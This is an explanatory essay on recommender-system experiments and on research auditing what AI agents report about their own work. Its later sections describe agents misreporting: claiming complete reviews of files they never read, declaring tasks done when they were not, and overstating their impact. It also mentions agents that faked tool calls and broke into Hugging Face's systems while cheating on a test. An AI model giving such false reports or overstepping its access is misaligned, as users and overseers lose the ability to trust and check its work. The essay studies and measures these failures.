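*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a randomised experiment on users of one of China's largest short-video apps. For a week in spring 2022, the app promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its recommender ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen 10% of users, until each had received one. The researchers analysed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 others.

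Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The treated group nevertheless used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and 2.18% more overall. Its total use remained about 1% higher for the next six weeks, and its night-time use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. The treatment had no effect on users who never opened the app at night, or on live broadcasts, which the change to the video feed did not cover.

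The researchers estimate that night-time use rose by 93% among users who saw a reminder because of the campaign. However, they used the average user's night-time use as the baseline. People who are on the app at 3 a.m. normally use it more at night than the average user does, so the increase relative to their own habits was probably smaller.

The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that the reminders supplied the missing evidence. After the campaign, treated users continued to receive more videos from categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content. The share of recommended videos that users chose to watch also rose in most categories. This rise had no clear link to celebrity content, which counts against the reminders having worked simply as advertising for celebrities.

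Randomisation establishes that the campaign increased use, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. Celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% to 2.06% of recommendations during the campaign, while games rose from 3.92% to 4.07%. People who stay up later may also see a different mix of videos because of the hour. The researchers report that celebrity recommendations increased most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A direct test would exclude the campaign's data from retraining for a random half of the treated users.

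### Test groups that train the same model

In a randomised test of a recommender, the treatment of one group can easily affect the other group, because both groups' clicks often go into the same training data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

Brennan and colleagues examined a test on a global recommender in which users in a quarter of countries received more recently published content. Engagement with recent content also rose in some control countries, and it rose more where users tended to watch the same things as users in the treated countries. This suggests that treated users' responses changed what the recommender showed in control countries. The evidence is a correlation between countries, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not fully rigorous.

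Shared data can even make the worse recommender win. Suppose a service has two videos, one liked by 60% of viewers and the other by 40%. A "greedy" recommender shows each video once, then always shows the one with the higher average rating. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the first viewer of the better video dislikes it and the first viewer of the worse one likes it. The greedy recommender then shows the worse video forever, because that one like keeps its average above the better video's average of zero. An "exploring" recommender chooses at random 5% of the time, so it eventually learns which video is better.

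| Recommender | Likes lost per 1,000 recommendations, running alone | Likes lost when the two share data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | At least 32 on average | Almost none |
| Exploring | 5 | 5 |

The exploring recommender would be much better for the whole service, but the test would favour the greedy one, which benefits from the other's exploration without doing any itself. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that this reversal occurs with several standard exploring algorithms. If the worse recommender is worse because it explores too much, the test still picks the right winner. They suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users. If the service's overall performance then falls, the test may have picked the wrong recommender.

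Brennan and colleagues compared three ways to reduce the bias. Training each group's model only on its own data gives each model less data, which affects the smaller group more. Dividing the items as well as the users, as Su and colleagues did, also shrinks each recommender's catalogue. Assigning whole countries or clusters of similar users to one treatment avoids both problems but makes estimates less precise and leaves some overlap between groups. In simulations, all three methods reduced the bias. In the worst cases, it had inflated estimates of how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly ten times.

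The control group in the sleep-reminder experiment also shared a model with the treated users, so the recommendations it received may have moved in the same direction as theirs. The researchers therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds.

### Search and lasting changes in taste

The Amazon studies estimate the effect of one product's recommendations while the rest of the site stays the same. If Amazon removed all its recommendations, shoppers would learn to search more, so Sharma and colleagues expect the recommender's total effect to be smaller than their figures imply.

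An experiment includes this adaptation if it withholds all recommendations from some users for long enough. *How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?* describes a randomised experiment at an online bookshop, where personalised recommendations made customers 12.4% more likely to buy and increased the value of their baskets by 1.7%. The study attributes most of this to customers considering more books. That explanation needs stronger assumptions than the estimate of the total effect, because the experiment randomised the recommendations but not the number of books customers considered.

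The Netflix study counts viewing that began with a search, so it does not record lost engagement when a user searches for a film instead of finding it on the home page. But its simulations assume that worse recommendations would not make people more willing to search. The automated YouTube accounts that followed recommendations never searched.

Slow changes in taste are harder to detect. The Netflix model infers taste from viewing history, so if years of recommendations made someone a fan of crime dramas, the model would treat that as a taste the user already had and count its effect on viewing as selection. Measuring such a change would require giving a randomly chosen group different recommendations for years. The sleep-reminder study followed users for about two months and measured what they watched, not whether they were glad they had watched it. Zielnicki and colleagues also avoid precise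 claims about whether Netflix's recommendations make users better off.

### How field results compare with simulations

The field evidence on homogenisation is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues note that recommenders can lead individuals to explore more widely while total demand becomes more concentrated, a pattern known as the diversity paradox. Other field research has found that individual listening becomes less diverse over time. The simulations in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) mostly reproduced the paradox, with overall diversity falling by as much as 28%. The most accurate recommender was an exception, because overall diversity fell at first as users relied on it more but nearly returned to its original level when they followed it completely.

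The Netflix estimates also depend heavily on the algorithm. Matrix factorisation, one of the methods in Chaney and colleagues' simulated community, would concentrate viewing much more than the current recommender does. The current recommender concentrates viewing only slightly more than random recommendations would. But this is weak evidence about feedback loops, because the study did not simulate repeated retraining. It also measured how viewing was spread across titles, whereas Chaney and colleagues measured whether users became more alike than their tastes warranted.

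Field measurements better support the claim that a recommender's responses to users can prolong a small change. The sleep-reminder campaign directly altered at most about one in 400 of a treated user's daily recommendations, and its effects lasted for weeks. Those effects shrank over that time, whereas the excess similarity in Chaney and colleagues' simulation kept growing. The YouTube experiment found no steady movement towards partisan content, but this does not contradict Carroll and colleagues' simulations of shifting preferences, because the experiment used automated viewers, which had no preferences to shift.

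## Audits of what AI agents report about their own impact

Agents built on language models end most tasks with a written report, and users often rely on that report instead of measuring the agent's impact. Recommender systems produce no such report, so researchers have to measure their influence.

Suppose a company asks an agent to chase 100 unpaid invoices. A week later the agent reports that it emailed every customer, that 60 have paid, and that its reminders brought in those payments. The company can check the first claim against a log of sent emails and the second against its bank account. To check the third, it also needs a counterfactual baseline, which is the number of customers who would have paid anyway. If that number is 55, the reminders brought in 5 payments, and the agent has overstated its impact twelvefold even if it sent every email and counted every payment correctly.

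### Claims about work done

An *overclaim* is a report of work or completion that the agent's own record contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to measure how often agents overclaim on jobs they could have finished. Each of its five jobs involves reviewing a set of files: a software team's backlog, a collection of mathematical proofs, the code of a billing service, a set of infrastructure settings and a payments service about to launch. The files for each job fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompt asks the agent to explain the scope of its review. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

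The researchers used the record of tool calls to determine which files each agent had read. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent or a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts). Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Another language model then compared each final report with the list of unread files. The table gives the results for seven of the models and for all twelve together.

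| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: did not mention it | Incomplete runs: claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
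| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs) | 0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

In 80.4% of incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always either claimed a complete review or admitted the gap, and it made the false claim more often. Grok-4.6 rarely made false claims and usually did not mention the gap.

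Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by reviews that touched every file. They missed more because the agents had not read enough. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. Admitting a gap doesn't improve the review, but the user then knows to look again.

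In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Agents required to use them were more likely to touch every file. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed close to 100% for the GPT models. Delegation also changed which reviews remained incomplete, so this result doesn't establish that delegating makes agents less honest. If delegation mostly completed reviews whose gaps the agent would otherwise have admitted, the misleading share of the rest would rise without any report becoming less honest.

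The percentages apply to demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence across many connected files because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Several of the models now have newer versions. Overclaiming also occurs in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

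### Claims about results

An agent can carry out every step in its log and still be wrong about the outcome, for instance if it changes the wrong booking. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied *false success*, in which an agent reports that a task is complete but the state of the environment shows it is not. The main data were 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families in tau2-bench, a customer service simulation that checks whether the final state matches what the task required.

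| Type of task | Runs that failed | Failures that were false successes | All runs that were false successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 22% | 45% | 9.8% |
| Retail | 22% | 47% | 10.5% |
| Telecom | 11% | 3% | 0.4% |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 44–52% for airline and retail failures, slightly wider than its detailed results. In those tasks, only the agent could change the records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could independently check the system's state, which made false claims easier to expose. That may be why false success was so much rarer there, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis. Only one set of tasks let the customer check, with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks may differ from flight changes and refunds in other ways. A better test would use the same tasks and vary only whether the customer can check.

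Advani identified false successes from the wording of the agent's last message in failed runs. The count may therefore include agents that made a change and sincerely believed it was the right one, which would not be overclaiming. A second dataset, which doesn't rely on wording, comes from AppWorld, where coding agents use simulated email, payment and music apps. Some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. The models were much older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the analysis excluded agents that always recorded success and runs with no record.

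A company might use another language model to read the transcript and catch false successes. Advani tried five judge models, released in 2024 and 2025, with several kinds of instructions. None achieved an AUC above 0.65 (chance is 0.5) at separating false successes from real ones in tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was complete.

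A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks. If staff could review a tenth of all runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half the runs it flagged were false alarms, and its accuracy fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It also relies on how agents write. When Advani reworded honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the classifier and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases.

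### Claims about making a difference

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested whether an agent could tell if its own changes were helping. The agent edited a website to get more simulated visitors to sign up. It made one round of changes in each of six cycles and could not see the sign-up data directly. After each cycle, an evaluator decided whether to keep the changes. In one condition, the evaluator accepted the agent's account. In another, a stronger language model judged the changes after reading the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. In the third, a separate program kept the changes only if sign-ups rose.

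The agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change would increase sign-ups, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of the cycles.

| What decided whether to keep a change | Kept changes that did not help | Highest sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the transcript and files | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
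| Measured sign-ups | 0% (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Sign-ups started at 33.3 on average, so even the agent that judged itself more than doubled them. In one run, it cut unnecessary steps and wrote a clearer headline, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three cycles. It then added a customer testimonial and other common marketing features, expecting each to help, but sign-ups fell to 91.

The stronger model accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 38% of those that did. Its reasons were often sensible, but nothing it could read showed how these particular visitors would respond. Park and Choi then gave the same model a task in which success could be checked in the files themselves, with requirements such as an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text, and it made no wrong decisions. When an agent was trusted to judge itself, useless changes were still accepted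 half the time.

Park and Choi conclude that open-ended goals need an evaluator with access to the outside world. Such access was enough to measure impact in their experiment because the simulation used the same visitors in every cycle and nothing else changed, so any rise in sign-ups had to come from the agent's edit. On a real website, sign-ups might rise from 100 to 120 in the week before a holiday even though the agent's edit reduced them by 10. An evaluator that only read the sign-up count would credit the agent with a gain of 20. To detect the loss, the company would have to show the old page to randomly chosen visitors during the same week.

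The experiment was a small pilot, with one agent model and three runs per condition. Park and Choi chose how each feature of the page affected the simulated visitors, so the 56% figure would change with different choices. They also revised their definition of failure after drafting their plan. The original definition included only changes with exactly zero effect, and none of the accepted changes met it because every unhelpful one made things worse.

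### Explaining failures and sharing credit

Agents also misjudge their contribution when they explain failures. If a program runs too slowly, its author might blame the server, while a reviewer might blame the code. Psychologists call this pattern in people *actor-observer asymmetry*. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models for it in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures that could be explained either by the agent's own mistakes or by outside causes. Each model read every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, and chose each time whether to blame the agent or something else.

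In the 100 cases where two agents worked together, models blamed outside causes when playing the agent but blamed the agent when playing the auditor 23–31% of the time. They did the reverse in 3–10% of cases. Random inconsistency would produce both patterns about equally often, so the imbalance is evidence of a bias. But the models were playing a part in a story that GPT-5.1 wrote, so the test doesn't measure how they explain failures they caused themselves.

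When the agent in the story was working for a person, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both points of view in 94 of 100 cases, compared with 42 when the other party was an agent. The causes were deliberately ambiguous, so more self-blame is not necessarily more accurate. The model may be reluctant to blame a human user, but Li and colleagues leave the reason open.

They also used tasks in which they could establish the cause. An agent answered questions from documents retrieved by a search. If the search had missed the necessary evidence, the agent could not have answered correctly, but a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence was the agent's own mistake. On financial questions, a small model trained to consider both explanations and rewarded for naming the right one was 71.2% accurate in diagnosing cases, compared with 54.9% for the best of three larger models without this training.

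In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a game in which venturing further offered a larger reward but a greater risk of attack. Each agent chose a distance, and the game used the midpoint of the two choices. Each agent then rated its own share of the credit or blame for the outcome from 0 to 1. If partners' ratings were consistent, they would add up to 1, and agents would assign themselves one half on average after both successes and failures. Instead, agents claimed on average 0.031 more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. People playing the same game showed a larger gap of 0.081. All 800 agents used one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, so other models could behave differently.

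### How much AI adds to people's work

People also find it hard to judge what an AI system has contributed to their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to METR (2026), the developers had overestimated AI's benefit by 40 percentage points on average. They did each task only once, with or without AI, so they could not compare the two directly.

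Better AI tools have made the trial harder to repeat. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

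Randomising the remaining tasks cannot correct for this. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If the developer submits only the others, even a perfectly run trial will find no effect. Becker and colleagues therefore think AI speeds up these developers more than the study's estimates suggest, but they consider the data very weak evidence of how much.

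Giving everybody the same task avoids that selection. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, gave participants eight hours to speed up a model-training script. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the baseline is an older AI model, the result measures the progress between the two models, not the value of having AI at all.

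Surveys are easier to run but depend on people's own estimates of what they would have done without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, while their median estimate for speed was 3 times. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because AI makes it worthwhile to do less important jobs, such as building a dashboard that nobody would have made by hand. Epoch AI similarly notes that estimating how long an engineer would have needed to write the same code without AI gives only an upper limit on the time saved, because the engineer would have built less or built something different. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed.

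Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes ways to track how much of AI development AI itself performs. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Advani's results are a reason to check such ratings against other evidence, since confident wording easily swayed the judges in that study. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

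Even if accurate, the 26% figure would show who did the work, not how much difference Claude made. Claude's contribution to the pace of research would be zero if staff would otherwise have done the same work just as quickly, but it could be much more than 26% if other projects had to wait for that work.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but it could not compare Anthropic with a similar company doing the same research without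 AI. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Dishonesty and ignorance

Confounding cannot explain overclaims, such as an agent saying it read a file it never opened. The agent's record of its own tool calls is enough to show that the claim is false, whereas the film recommender's log was misleading because it did not record users' tastes.

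Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. If a grader cannot tell finished work from a convincing summary of unfinished work, both earn the same reward, and the summary takes less effort. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, which supports the first explanation. OverclaimBench tested neither explanation, because that would require changing how a model was trained.

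OpenAI responded to the problem in o3 by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The problem therefore persists, but we can't tell whether the training helped because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison.

A false report also does not prove an intention to deceive. An agent may lose track of what it has read during a long session, or repeat a subagent's claim without checking it, which Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 can do. To test for forgetting, researchers could ask an agent to list the files it has not opened, just before it writes its report. If the list is correct and the agent still claims a complete review, forgetting does not explain the false claim.

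An agent can more easily be sincere when it makes a false claim about its impact. Park and Choi's agent had to predict the effect of each change before anyone had measured it, and its predictions were reasonable by the standards of ordinary marketing advice. But ignorance does not fully excuse its confidence. An agent without a baseline can honestly say that it does not know what difference it made. And in the condition with measured sign-ups, the agent learned after each cycle whether its change had worked, yet it still predicted an improvement every time.

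### Checking and improving agents' reports

The easiest improvement is to attach evidence to each claim. The software that runs a coding agent could automatically add a list of unopened files to every report, so the user would not have to rely on the agent to mention them. The report would also need to show how much of each file the agent read, because in 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs in which the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines.

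The log must also be outside the agent's control. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

To check an agent's claims about results, an evaluator needs its own access to the database, bank account or website. The agent may not need detailed feedback from the evaluator. When Park and Choi told their agent only whether the evaluator had accepted each change, without the sign-up numbers, it averaged 110.0 sign-ups at the end, close to the 113.0 it reached with full feedback. However, an external measure can be too narrow. In one cycle the agent removed email verification, and measured sign-ups rose by 7. The judge that read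 the files rejected the change because the extra sign-ups would be unverified, an objection many companies would share.

Claims about impact require a comparison with what would have happened without the agent's action, and the evidence for them will often be uncertain. An agent could report a probability or a range instead of a single figure, and developers could reward it for accuracy. They would need to be careful with those rewards when the agent can influence the outcome it predicts. Any lesson the agent writes from a single result may also reflect only luck.

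The company with the unpaid invoices could have the agent send reminders to 50 randomly chosen customers and none to the other 50 for a week. If 30 customers in the first group pay and 27 in the second do, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points, or 3 extra payments, with a 95% interval from about −13 to +25 points. In an accurate report, the agent would give the number of emails sent and payments received, and say that the trial was too small to show whether the reminders had helped.
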